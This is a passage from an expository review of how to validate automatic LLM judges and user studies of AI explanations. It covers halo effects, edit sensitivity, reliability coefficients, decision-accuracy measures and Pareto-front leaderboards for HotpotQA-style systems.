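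The coherence score also barely varied. The judge gave full marks to 59 of the 60 interpretations that people rated. On a scale from 1 to 5, four of the five models averaged between 4.994 and 5. Command R+ was ahead of Llama 4 Scout by 0.003, or about half a mark in total over 712 responses marked from 0 to 1. If these two models had ranked in the opposite order, the correlation with human coherence would have been 0.67, and the correlation with accuracy would still have been 0.63. The apparent mix-up therefore depends on a negligible difference. The data do show, however, that the coherence score could hardly distinguish good interpretations from poor ones.

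Han and colleagues selected examples of extreme disagreement between people and the judge, so the examples do not show how often the problem occurs. In one, a speaker said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not said so explicitly. In another, a speaker said, "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay." A model described this as extensive experience as an educator, and people gave the description 2.22 while the judge gave it 5. These examples suggest that the judge's scores depended on literal similarity to the excerpt, which would also be a poor way to judge an explanation that draws a sensible conclusion from its sources.

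### Halo

Psychologists use the term "halo" for a rater's general impression affecting their ratings of separate qualities. For example, a judge may give an explanation high marks for accuracy because of its style. As with the leaderboard ratings, halo is hard to distinguish from real connections between the qualities. In the study of counterfactual explanations, a single dimension accounted for 74% of the variation in people's five ratings, which could reflect halo or real connections.

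Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate these possibilities using student essays with marks on several criteria. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a statistical model that predicts each mark from the essay's general quality, the rater's strictness and the difficulty of the criterion.
2. Subtract the predicted marks from the actual ones.
3. Correlate what is left over between criteria, separately for each rater.

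If a judge gives many essays unexpectedly high marks for both grammar and argument, the differences between the actual and expected marks will correlate across the two categories, and this correlation is the estimate of halo.

Twelve automatic judges marking Portuguese essays had an average halo value of 0.26. Trained people marking two sets of English essays had values from 0.00 to 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, so the judges seemed to show at least as much halo as people. But when Sunkavalli had the judges mark the English essays too and analysed everyone together, people showed more halo than the judges. On one set, the median for the judges was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, the median for the judges was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters.

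The human marks were the same in both analyses, but their estimated halo was far higher in the joint analysis. The estimate therefore seems to depend heavily on which raters the model includes. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, and there is no good evidence yet that judges show more halo than trained people.

A simple way to reduce halo is to have judges mark each criterion in a separate call. When six judges did this instead of marking all criteria at once, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with a reduction for five of the six. This is worth trying for explanations, for example by having a judge rate utility and consistency in separate calls. Lower halo does not guarantee that either rating is accurate, because a judge could mark two qualities independently and be wrong about both.

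### Edits that should and should not change the verdict

A more direct test of construct validity is to change the quality in question and see whether the judge notices. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, did this with scientific claims that went beyond their evidence. They use two measures:

S = share of edits that leave the quality unchanged after which the verdict stays the same

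R = share of edits that change the quality after which the verdict changes

A good judge needs both a high S and a high R. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an S of 1 but an R of 0, and these values are reversed for a judge that changes its verdict after every edit. Most research on biases in judges has measured only S, for example by checking whether the verdict changes with the formatting.

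A language model made the edits by rewriting sentences, and a second one checked them. Three people then decided whether each new version claimed more than the old one. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits intended to change the claim. Seven other models served as judges, and each gave a graded score. Chen and colleagues turned these scores into verdicts using a cut-off that kept S at 0.90 or above for every judge.

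The average S was 0.945, but the average R was only 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561. The judges detected 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but only 21% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". The low rate for hedges is worrying for explanations, because "the drug may have caused the rash" and "the drug caused the rash" should lead a reader to very different conclusions.

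The comparison slightly favors the human annotators, who saw both versions side by side, whereas the judges apparently graded each one separately. A judge may also detect a small change without changing its score enough to cross the cut-off. Even so, developers often use judges to grade one explanation at a time, and a judge that reacts this weakly will accept many overconfident explanations.

Chen and colleagues also show why ordinary validation can miss the problem. They trained simple programs to predict the preferred response in several public datasets using only surface features, such as length and punctuation. On MT-Bench, where the preferences are human votes, the best program was right 67.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge that agrees with 67% of those votes may therefore be detecting only surface features.

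Trying to control for length can create a new bias. Another dataset, RewardBench, required the preferred response to be no longer than the other one, so always choosing the shorter response is right for 59.7% of the pairs. RM-Bench deliberately varies the style of both responses, and the surface program was right for only 54.7% of its pairs.

### Reliability without human ratings

Checking whether an LLM judge's own marks are consistent avoids the expense of human ratings, but it can mislead as a test of the judge's validity, as Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims it might contain. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each claim as present or absent, and its output was usable for 180 of the answers.

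The judge did this well. Its totals correlated at 0.92 with the true totals, and it misjudged only 4.7% of the claims. Nearly all its errors were lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the absent claims but rejected only 0.1% of the present ones. These are probably the most encouraging results for judges of anything like a written explanation, though the task was easier than judging coherence or trustworthiness because each claim was either present or absent.

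Zhu then calculated the internal consistency of the marks with KR-20, a version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items. It can be approximated with the Spearman-Brown formula, using checklist items in place of raters. The ten items had an average correlation of 0.098, so:

consistency = 10 × 0.098 / (1 + 9 × 0.098) = 0.52

The low coefficient of 0.52 reflects how Zhu made the answers and does not show that the judge was unreliable. The true marks, which contain no errors, also give 0.52. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers differed in completeness moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

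*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer et al., 2025) calculated Cronbach's alpha for each criterion and compared it across four judges on one benchmark. Zhu accepts that using the same benchmark for every judge makes the comparison fairer, but points out that alpha still may not rank judges by accuracy. A judge that repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake about a response looks more consistent, and a halo effect could raise consistency in the same way.

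### How to validate a judge of explanations

The steps below combine these tests into a procedure for a developer who wants to use a judge for two of the leaderboard study's ratings, utility and consistency.

**1. The developer collects human ratings for each criterion.** The raters should resemble the intended users, and several should rate each explanation without seeing the judge's scores. Most of the explanations should come from real systems of the kind the developer wants to compare. Different people should rate utility and consistency, to limit how much a rater's impression of one affects the rating of the other.

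**2. The judge should work under the same conditions as the raters.** It should receive the same wording and information, without the names of systems or explanation methods, and score each criterion in a separate call. If nearly all the marks are at the top of the scale, the developer should revise the instructions before calculating correlations, because such marks cannot separate good explanations from adequate ones.

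**3. The developer should correlate every judge score with every human rating.** The judge's utility and consistency scores should each correlate more strongly with human ratings of the same criterion than with ratings of the other. The developer should never pool different criteria in one correlation, because some criteria receive higher marks than others. As with other scores, the developer should compare explanations of the same question and resample whole systems.

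**4. Editing the explanations.** The edits should include some that ought to change the mark and some that ought not to, and people should confirm which are which. How an edit should affect the mark depends on the criterion. The table gives examples for an explanation of the Ghanzi answer that contains both necessary sentences.

| Edit | Utility mark | Consistency mark |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence with the Kalahari's area | Should fall | Should fall |
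| Keep the explanation but change the answer to 117,910 km² | Should stay high | Should fall |
| Present the same sentences as a bulleted list | Should stay the same | Should stay the same |

The second edit is a useful check for a halo effect. People in the leaderboard study rated good evidence paired with random answers high for utility but low for consistency. A judge that sharply lowers both marks is probably reacting to the wrong answer instead of assessing whether the evidence helps the reader detect it. The developer should report S and R separately for each criterion.

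**5. Control for length.** The simplest check is to predict the human ratings from the number of words alone, and require the judge to do clearly better. A partial correlation shows how much of the judge's agreement with people remains once length is taken into account:

partial correlation = (r_JH − r_JL × r_HL) / √((1 − r_JL²) × (1 − r_HL²))

Suppose the judge's marks correlate with human ratings at 0.50 and with explanation length at 0.60, and human ratings correlate with length at 0.50. Controlling for length, the partial correlation between marks and ratings is 0.20 / 0.69 = 0.29, so length could account for much of the original agreement. But this adjustment can go too far, because a longer explanation may be more useful if its extra length comes from more evidence. Comparing explanations of about the same length avoids having to decide how much credit length deserves.

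Chen and colleagues tried to lengthen explanations without changing their meaning, but their language model added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. After they filtered these out, the annotators still disagreed about whether a more precise description of something changed the meaning, so the researchers had to drop both kinds of lengthening edit from the study.

**6. Comparing the marks themselves.** Correlations do not show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. Sunkavalli's twelve judges all had correlations with human marks between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks for the same Portuguese essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Such differences hardly matter if a developer uses one judge to rank several systems, but they matter a great deal if the developer hides every explanation with a mark below 4. Adjusting each judge's average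 to match people's on 100 essays reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160. A developer who uses a pass mark should therefore also report how many explanations the judge accepts that people reject, and how many it rejects that people accept.

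## Checking rated usefulness against what people do

Participants in the leaderboard study rated whether an explanation helped them decide if an answer was correct, but they could have been wrong about that. An explanation may seem helpful because it is fluent or supports what the reader already believes, without making them any better at spotting mistakes. An automatic score that tracked such ratings perfectly would be just as misleading. Sun defines an explanation's utility as whether it helps people achieve a goal, such as making more accurate decisions, so researchers have to look at the decisions themselves to test it.

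### Measuring decisions

A user who accepts or rejects an answer can be right or wrong in two ways:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| Answer is wrong | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

If each outcome is a share of all the answers, then:

correct judgments = correct acceptance + correct rejection

overestimation = share of answers accepted − share of answers that are right = false acceptance − false rejection

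False acceptance is usually the most serious error, because the user leaves with a wrong answer and no reason to doubt it. Overestimation measures whether people trust a system too much overall, but it can be low even when users make many mistakes. If users wrongly accept 20% of the answers and wrongly reject another 20%, overestimation is zero.

These measures also depend on how often the system is right. Suppose system A is right 90% of the time and its users accept every answer. Their judgments are correct 90% of the time, with 10% false acceptance. System B is right 60% of the time, and its users accept all the right answers and reject half of the wrong ones. Their judgments are correct only 80% of the time, with 20% false acceptance, even though they are better at catching errors than A's users. Researchers should therefore also report the share of right answers that people accept and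 the share of wrong answers that they accept, which is 100% for A and 50% for B.

Time is harder to interpret because a quick decision may be easy or careless. According to Schuff's dissertation, participants in the leaderboard study spent an average of 41 seconds on a question when they saw the annotated answer and sentences, and 44 seconds when the sentences were irrelevant. Yet they rated the version with irrelevant sentences as the most mentally demanding. Presumably they soon saw that the sentences were useless and guessed.

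### The 2020 user study

Schuff and colleagues measured participants' decisions in the user study they published with LocA and FARM. They drew 25 questions at random from HotpotQA's development set and recruited 40 participants. Each participant saw all the questions in random order, with answers and explanations from one source: the 2019 baseline, Select & Forget, the system with the extra training term, or the annotations. Because the questions were the same for every source, no system could get easier ones than another, as could happen in the later leaderboard study.

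For every question, participants said whether they thought the answer was correct and whether they had already known it. They also rated their confidence and how much the explanation helped them decide. The researchers checked by hand which answers were right, so that "Firth of Clyde, Scotland" counted as a match for "Firth of Clyde". They discarded 12.1% of responses, either because the participant already knew the answer or because the response took less than 15 seconds or more than five minutes. Removing the known answers makes the remaining decisions a better test of the explanations.

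Both new systems improved people's decisions, although their joint-F1 was lower than the baseline's. In the table, the first three columns of results show changes from the baseline in percentage points, and the last shows the level of overestimation.

| System | Correct judgments | False acceptance | False rejection | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 baseline | – | – | – | 2.93% |
| Select & Forget | +9.17 | −9.25 | +0.08 | −6.40% |
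| Extra training term | +10.79 | −6.43 | −4.36 | 0.87% |

The changes in false rejection can be calculated from the others, since correct judgments, false acceptances and false rejections must add up to 100%. The calculated changes reproduce the published overestimation figures to within 0.01 points. Select & Forget's improvement came entirely from fewer false acceptances, while the extra training term reduced both kinds of error. Participants were slightly too suspicious of Select & Forget, but Schuff and colleagues consider this better, in settings such as medicine, than too much trust.

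The improvements are probably real, but the study was small. If each source had ten participants, about 220 judgments remained per source. If about 75% of those were correct, chance would typically shift the difference between two systems by about 4 points, or more if participants differed in skill. Differences of 9 to 11 points are hard to attribute to chance, but the 1.6-point difference between the two new systems could easily be due to it.

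Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that better answers can also reduce overestimation. That is unlikely to be the main reason here, because neither system beat the baseline's answer-F1 of 0.638 on the full development set. Select & Forget scored 0.600, and the model trained with the extra term scored 0.636. The systems' accuracy could still have differed on the 25 questions.

Participants made the highest share of correct judgments with the annotations, partly because all the annotated answers were right. A participant who accepted every one without reading the explanations would have scored 100%.

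### Which scores predicted the decisions?

Schuff and colleagues ranked the systems by each automatic score and by each measure of behaviour, then looked for pairs of rankings that were identical or exactly reversed. The table shows the main pairs.

| Measure | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | Extra training term | Select & Forget | Baseline |
| False acceptance | Baseline | Extra training term | Select & Forget |
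| Time per question | Extra training term | Baseline | Select & Forget |
| Answer-F1 | Baseline | Extra training term | Select & Forget |
| Supporting-fact F1 | Select & Forget | Baseline | Extra training term |
| Joint-F1 | Baseline | Select & Forget | Extra training term |
| LocA and FARM(4) | Select & Forget | Extra training term | Baseline |
| FARM(1) | Extra training term | Select & Forget | Baseline |

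LocA and FARM(4) ranked the systems in the same order as a developer trying to avoid false acceptance would. Joint-F1 gave a different order, the exact reverse of the order for correct judgments. Schuff and colleagues conclude that their scores are better than the standard ones at predicting what users do, and could be used to choose between systems.

These rankings cover only the three systems, although Schuff's dissertation describes the comparison as covering all four sources, including the annotations. In the original rank table, the systems have the same order from highest to lowest on answer-F1 and on false acceptance. The annotations would break this match because they have a perfect answer-F1 and no false acceptances. FARM also cannot be calculated for the annotations, since there is no system to run again after deleting sentences.

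The published Pearson correlations show the same pattern. Recalculated from the three systems alone, the correlation with correct judgments is −0.97 for joint-F1 and 0.92 for LocA, and both match the printed values. But the printed correlation of 0.88 between LocA and false acceptance seems to be wrong. It would mean that people accepted more wrong answers from systems with a higher LocA. The recalculated value is −1.00, which agrees with the rank table.

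Three systems can be ranked in only six orders, so a random ranking has a one in six chance of matching any particular order. The study also compared 19 automatic measures with ten measures of behaviour. By a count of the rank table, 62 of the 190 comparisons gave an identical or exactly reversed order. Random rankings would give about 63 on average.

Schuff and colleagues designed LocA and FARM before the study, so they did not pick them afterwards as the best two of 19 scores. But the behaviour that FARM matched depended on how many sentences it removed. FARM(4) matched false acceptance, whereas FARM(1), which removes only one sentence, matched correct judgments. The rankings of systems by these two behaviours differ only in the order of the two new systems, and the study was too small to show which of those was better.

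The most solid result is that joint-F1 ranked the baseline first, even though the baseline had the fewest correct judgments and the most false acceptances. A developer who chose by joint-F1 would therefore have picked the worst system on both measures. LocA and FARM both ranked the baseline last, which is encouraging, but a random score would do that one time in three.

### Preferring one explanation and deciding better with another

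The rank table leaves out the participants' ratings of helpfulness, so it does not show whether people made better decisions with the explanations they found more helpful. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. Participants looked at 24 photographs of food and decided whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI gave recommendations, and the researchers made a quarter of them wrong.

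For half of the questions, the 65 participants who received explanations saw a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised, which the researchers call a deductive explanation. For the other half, they saw four photographs of plates that the AI had classed as similar, an inductive explanation. Users could catch a mistake by noticing a listed ingredient that wasn't there or photographs of a different kind of food.

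| | Ingredient list | Similar plates |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred this AI overall | 63% | 37% |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Helpfulness (1–5) | 3.92 | 3.65 |
| Right decisions when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Right decisions when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Participants preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more than the photographs, but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the lists. Total accuracy did not differ significantly, because the AI was usually right, and when it was, participants did about equally well with both kinds of explanation. The photographs would have had a clearer advantage if the AI had been wrong more often.

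The preference also depended on the task. In another experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide instead of making their own decisions about the food. This time 62% preferred the photographs, and accuracy was 64% with both kinds of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's decision forces people to study its explanations, whereas people making their own decisions can ignore an explanation that takes too much effort. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

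This matters for the HotpotQA ratings because the participants' only task was to judge answers. Someone who looks up the size of a desert while writing an email may read the explanation less carefully and prefer a different kind.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), users saw a model's decision on one input, rated an explanation of it, then predicted what the model would do after a change to the input. The researchers found no evidence that users predicted more accurately when they had rated the explanation higher, even after adjusting for some users giving higher ratings than others. They caution that this does not prove there is no relationship. The task also tested whether people understood the model, not whether they could tell that its answer was wrong.

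People can rightly rate one explanation as more useful than another and still make the same decision with either. When Schuff and colleagues showed random answers in the leaderboard study, participants found the annotated sentences far more useful than random sentences, but rejected almost all the answers either way. The annotated sentences gave them a good reason to reject an answer, but most of the answers were so bad that no one needed it. To find out whether an explanation helps people decide, researchers need answers plausible enough that people could misjudge them.

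### Explanations from language models

Language models can write convincing explanations for wrong answers, and Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that this may make people worse at detecting errors. If people rate such explanations as helpful, the systems that mislead them will get higher ratings.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested explanations written by the language model Qwen2.5. The 208 participants each checked eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they saw the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open the two documents the verdict was based on. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. The verdict was wrong for half of the claims.

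One group also saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents. A third group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. The column for appropriate choices below averages the share of right verdicts that people used and the share of wrong verdicts that they didn't use.

| Explanation | Helpfulness (1–5) | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Appropriate choices | Opened every document |
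|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 3.88 | 76.1% | 39.5% | 68.3% | 57% |
| Reasons for uncertainty | 3.80 | 71.4% | 32.1% | 69.6% | 55% |
| Restatement only | 3.32 | 72.8% | 35.5% | 68.7% | 83% |

Participants rated both kinds of written explanation significantly more helpful than the restatement, but their choices hardly differed. The group that gave the highest helpfulness ratings used slightly more of the AI's right verdicts and slightly more of its wrong ones, but neither difference was significant. A cautious person might also reasonably choose "do more research" even when the AI seems right, so that choice is not quite the same as rejecting the verdict.

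The explanations may still have saved people work. People who had them were much less likely to open every document, yet they made appropriate choices about as often as people who didn't. This could become a problem if an explanation misrepresented a document, because fewer people would open the document to check.

Participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the evidence was behind links to other websites and only 10% to 28% of people clicked. They attribute the difference partly to the documents being available in the same window. If they are right, a system that displays its supporting sentences will influence decisions more than one that only links to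 them, even if both have the same supporting-fact F1.

People can also misjudge evidence that they do read. When Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was trustworthy. An explanation with a precise but wrong figure might therefore be particularly persuasive.

Trust ratings in this study were somewhat related to behaviour. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to use its verdicts (r = 0.425) and less likely to say they had relied on the documents (r = −0.29). Since half of the verdicts were wrong, higher trust was not necessarily a good result. The correlation between trust and use of the verdicts is also doubtful, because Warren and colleagues report negative correlations between the two within all three groups, and groups with such similar averages could hardly produce a clearly positive correlation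 when combined.

### Useful answers with bad citations

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had annotators examine answers from four search engines that write a response and cite web pages. They rated whether each response was "a helpful and informative answer to the query" before checking it against the cited pages. The ratings therefore measure how useful a response seemed to someone who had not yet looked at its sources.

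Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentences they accompany. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Each engine received 1,450 queries.

| Search engine | Perceived usefulness (1–5) | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
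| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

YouChat had the highest usefulness rating, although its citations fully supported only about one sentence in nine. Across the four engines, the correlation between usefulness and citation precision was −0.96.

Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains this. Bing Chat stayed closest to its sources' wording, so its citations usually supported its text, but the text did not always answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution. An engine that wrote more freely could give a more relevant answer that its sources did not support.

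The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than a correlation of −0.96 suggests. The correlation is based on only four averages, and the Fisher transformation gives a 95% interval from −1.00 to 0.07. The usefulness ratings also differ by less than 0.3 points. A correlation between engines does not show that an individual engine's more useful responses have worse citations.

Liu and colleagues collected these responses in early 2023. Agnoli and colleagues did not find the same pattern in their 2026 study of Google's AI Overviews, where answer quality and citation support were almost unrelated. That study used a language model's grades instead of people's ratings, so it cannot show what users think. Still, neither study gives developers a reason to treat a high usefulness rating as evidence of good citations.

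The two kinds of rating also measure different things. Liu and colleagues asked whether the response was useful, while the leaderboard study asked whether the explanation helped people judge the answer. Someone can reasonably find a response useful without knowing whether its citations are any good.

### Usefulness to a model

Some researchers measure an explanation's usefulness by giving it to another model and checking whether that model's predictions improve. *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirenius and colleagues, 2022) compared written explanations from models that generated only explanations with those from models that generated answers as well. Explanations from the explanation-only models scored higher for validity, factual correctness and similarity to human-written ones, but they were no more useful to a model making the final classification.

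Kunz and colleagues observe that the other explanations contained more invented material, which most measures penalise but which may have given the classifier useful context. How well a model used the explanations also depended on its training. On a question-answering dataset, models trained with human-written explanations learned to rely on them and then failed when given machine-written ones. Further training on machine-written explanations taught the models to tell reliable from unreliable information.

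This kind of usefulness differs from the one in the HotpotQA studies. For the Ghanzi question, a model that has memorised the Kalahari's area may need only the sentence naming the desert, while a reader who doesn't know the area also needs the sentence with the figure. A model might also benefit from an invented detail that would mislead a person. The results from Kunz and colleagues are therefore a reason not to replace tests with people with measures of a model's performance, but they do not show that raters misjudge what helps people.

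Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, examined how useful free-text explanations are to people. Neither the performance of the model that wrote an explanation nor the explanation's similarity to a human-written one was a good indicator of usefulness. Testing whether the explanation helped with similar new questions gave a better estimate. They turned this test into an automatic score, GEN-U, and used it to improve a model's explanations with little loss in the model's performance. The approach is promising because it measures help with a task, but a developer would still need to check the score against the decisions of the people who will use the system.

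### Why ratings are still worth collecting

People can usually choose whether to use a system. Schuff points out that an explanation can improve users' decisions and still fail in practice because they dislike it. He cites research in which people's acceptance of AI was related to how useful and trustworthy they thought it was. If the photographs of similar plates annoy users so much that they turn the explanations off, the photographs' advantage in catching errors is lost. Buçinca and colleagues likewise recommend using ratings alongside measures of performance.

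Ratings can also show that one explanation takes far more effort to understand than another, even when both lead to the same decisions. Decisions about wrong answers are also scarce when a system is good. If it answers 90% of questions correctly, a participant who gets 25 questions can rate all 25 explanations but will see only two or three wrong answers, which is too few to tell much about how well that person catches them.

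A developer can include extra wrong answers to get more data, as Warren and colleagues did when they made half of the verdicts wrong. But people who notice that a system is often wrong will probably become more suspicious, so their acceptance rates may not match those in normal use. The developer could run one test with many errors to compare how well explanations help people spot them, and another with the system's normal error rate to estimate how many wrong answers users will accept.

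In both tests, participants should decide whether to accept each answer, then rate its explanation, before learning whether they were right. The developer can then check, separately for right and wrong answers, whether people made better decisions with the explanations they rated as more helpful. If people are more likely to accept both right and wrong answers when they rate the explanations highly, the explanations are persuasive but don't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

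## Ranking systems and re-testing the scores

Ranking systems on a leaderboard requires choosing a score to order them by. Schuff and colleagues ranked the systems in their study by five criteria: joint-F1, LocA, the average of 14 automatic scores, a sum of three scores weighted by their factor loadings, and people's usability ratings. The table gives the resulting ranks for nine of the ten real systems, excluding DecompRC.

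| System | Joint-F1 | LocA | Average | Weighted sum | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FE2H on ALBERT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AMGN | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4= |
| Longformer | 3 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4= |
| S2G-large | 4 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| HGN | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Text-CAN | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4= |
| SAE | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4= |
| IRC | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| GRN | 9 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

FE2H on ALBERT comes first in every column, so someone who only wants the best system could use any column. On ratings that the comparison leaves out, five real systems had a higher average utility than FE2H on ALBERT, and participants accepted slightly more of Text-CAN's answers.

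S2G-large is fourth by joint-F1, third by usability and last by LocA. Its LocA was probably miscalculated, and the error also affects the two combined rankings. With a LocA of 0.97, like HGN's, S2G-large would be third in both.

The annotated answers and sentences lead every automatic ranking, but by usability they come only ninth of the fourteen systems compared (the paper's text says eighth), just below the annotated answers with all 41 sentences. Schuff and colleagues see this as a mismatch between what HotpotQA assumes users need and what the participants needed. The averages of 83.3 and 85.8 are weak evidence for that. Each comes from 20 usability answers, and the two totals differ by only three points. S2G-large's total is only two points above those of the four systems tied for fourth.

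A metric's ranking of systems can also change with the choice of reference texts. *References Matter* ranked summarization systems 100 times, each time against a random draw of human-written reference summaries. With one reference per document, the BLEU and ROUGE rankings from different draws agreed only very weakly to moderately, and some pairs were negatively correlated. HotpotQA also has just one annotated answer and one set of supporting facts per question, although short answers leave less room for variation than summaries do.

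### Weighting the scores

The weighted sum uses the three automatic scores that Schuff and colleagues found on the same factor as the explanation ratings:

weighted sum = 0.64 × joint recall + 0.56 × LocA + 0.53 × joint precision

Any fault in the factor analysis carries over into the ranking. For example, the sum excludes joint-F1, although the unprinted loading of joint-F1 on that factor may be almost as high as that of joint precision. The formula also uses raw scores, and LocA varies far more between these systems than the joint scores do, so LocA influences the order more than its weight suggests.

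There is a better way to combine scores. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, objects that a plain average treats all benchmarks as interchangeable, and instead estimates each model's position on a factor. With a single factor and standardised scores, the estimate is:

factor score = Σ(λ × z / ψ) / (1 + Σ(λ² / ψ))

Here z is the system's standardised score on a measure, λ is the measure's loading, and ψ is the share of its variance that the factor does not explain. Noisy measures therefore count for less. The method also gives a standard error, which for one factor is 1 / √(1 + Σ(λ² / ψ)).

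The three loadings above give a standard error of about 0.63, on a scale where the standard deviation between systems is 1. Two systems would have to be about 1.7 standard deviations apart for the difference to be clear. The gap needed is probably larger, because the formula assumes that the measures have independent errors, and the errors in joint precision and joint recall are not independent.

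Federiakin checked how well the factor model fitted results for 3,792 language models on one version of a leaderboard and 1,543 on another. Ten question-answering systems are far too few for such a check. Even if the model fits well, a factor score built from automatic scores still needs testing against human ratings.

### Pareto fronts

Schuff and colleagues prefer not to combine scores at all. They propose a leaderboard based on Pareto efficiency, an idea from economics. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Take six invented systems:

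| System | Answer score | Explanation score | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.70 | 2 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.85 | 2 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.65 | 3 |

1. Find the systems that no other system dominates. These are A, B and C, and they share first place. B dominates D, C dominates E, and several systems dominate F.
2. Remove A, B and C and look again. Nothing now dominates D or E, so they share second place.
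3. Repeat until no systems are left. F is alone on the third front.

The method doesn't require anyone to decide how much an explanation is worth compared with an answer. Changing the scale of a score makes no difference, so the method also works for ratings on a seven-point scale. Schuff and colleagues hope that using several scores will make it harder to over-optimise one of them. They cite research in which managers made better decisions when their pay depended on several measures of a strategy instead of one.

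They built one such leaderboard from the six human measures, including mental effort and completion time, and another from the automatic scores.

| Front | By human measures | By automatic scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Annotated answers and sentences; random answers, annotated sentences; FE2H on ALBERT; Longformer; S2G-large; HGN; Text-CAN; IRC | Annotated answers and sentences |
| 2 | AMGN; SAE; GRN; DecompRC; random answers and sentences; annotated answers, all sentences | Annotated answers, all sentences; random answers, annotated sentences; FE2H on ALBERT; AMGN |
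| 3 | Annotated answers, random sentences | Longformer; HGN; IRC; annotated answers, random sentences |
| 4 | | S2G-large; Text-CAN |
| 5 | | SAE; GRN |
| 6 | | DecompRC |
| 7 | | Random answers and sentences |

The human leaderboard absurdly places a system that gives random answers on the first front with FE2H on ALBERT, while AMGN, whose answers participants accepted 84% of the time, is on the second. The random answers came with good evidence, so participants rejected them quickly and with little effort. Four systems had shorter completion times, but all four took more effort, so none beat the random system on every measure. Longformer was better on everything except effort, where it averaged 5.0 and the random system averaged 4.6. Without that difference, which amounts to two points in total between two groups of five people, the random system would have dropped off the first front.

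IRC's first place is just as fragile. HGN did better on usability, consistency, correctness, effort and time, and both systems have a utility of 6.3. IRC can be on the first front only if its unrounded utility was higher than HGN's, by less than a tenth of a point. A system is on the second front because at least one system on the first front dominates it, but not every system on the first front has to. AMGN, for example, is on the second front but beats IRC on usability, correctness and time. Schuff and colleagues therefore misread the method when they write that IRC's combination of strengths dominates the systems on lower fronts.

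Schuff and colleagues concede two limits. One is that with many scores and few systems, nearly all the systems can end up on one front. If fifteen systems had unrelated scores, the first front would contain an average of 3.3 systems with two scores, 6.3 with three and 12.8 with six. The human leaderboard has eight systems on its first front, which is fewer than 12.8 because the ratings partly agree, but more than half of the systems.

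The other limit is that a developer can reach the first front by excelling on a single score. In the invented example, a system with 0.91 for answers and 0.10 for explanations would join A, B and C. Schuff and colleagues reply that a really impressive system would dominate everything on the old front and so form a new one by itself. That is true, but most useful improvements are too small to do this.

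A miscalculated score can also distort the ranking. Longformer has higher answer, supporting-fact and joint F1 than S2G-large, but if S2G-large's true LocA is above Longformer's 0.72, S2G-large belongs on at least the third front by automatic scores.

Pareto fronts seem most useful with two or three scores that measure clearly different things, and with a minimum standard for each. For instance, excluding any system if participants accepted fewer than half of its answers would have kept the random answers out. Differences that could easily be due to chance should count as ties.

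### Goodhart's law

A score that tracks human ratings now may not keep doing so. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. Suppose joint-F1 tracks helpfulness well among the first systems on a leaderboard. If developers then train systems to end their answers exactly where annotators would, joint-F1 will rise without the answers becoming more helpful to users, and the earlier correlation will not hold for the new systems.

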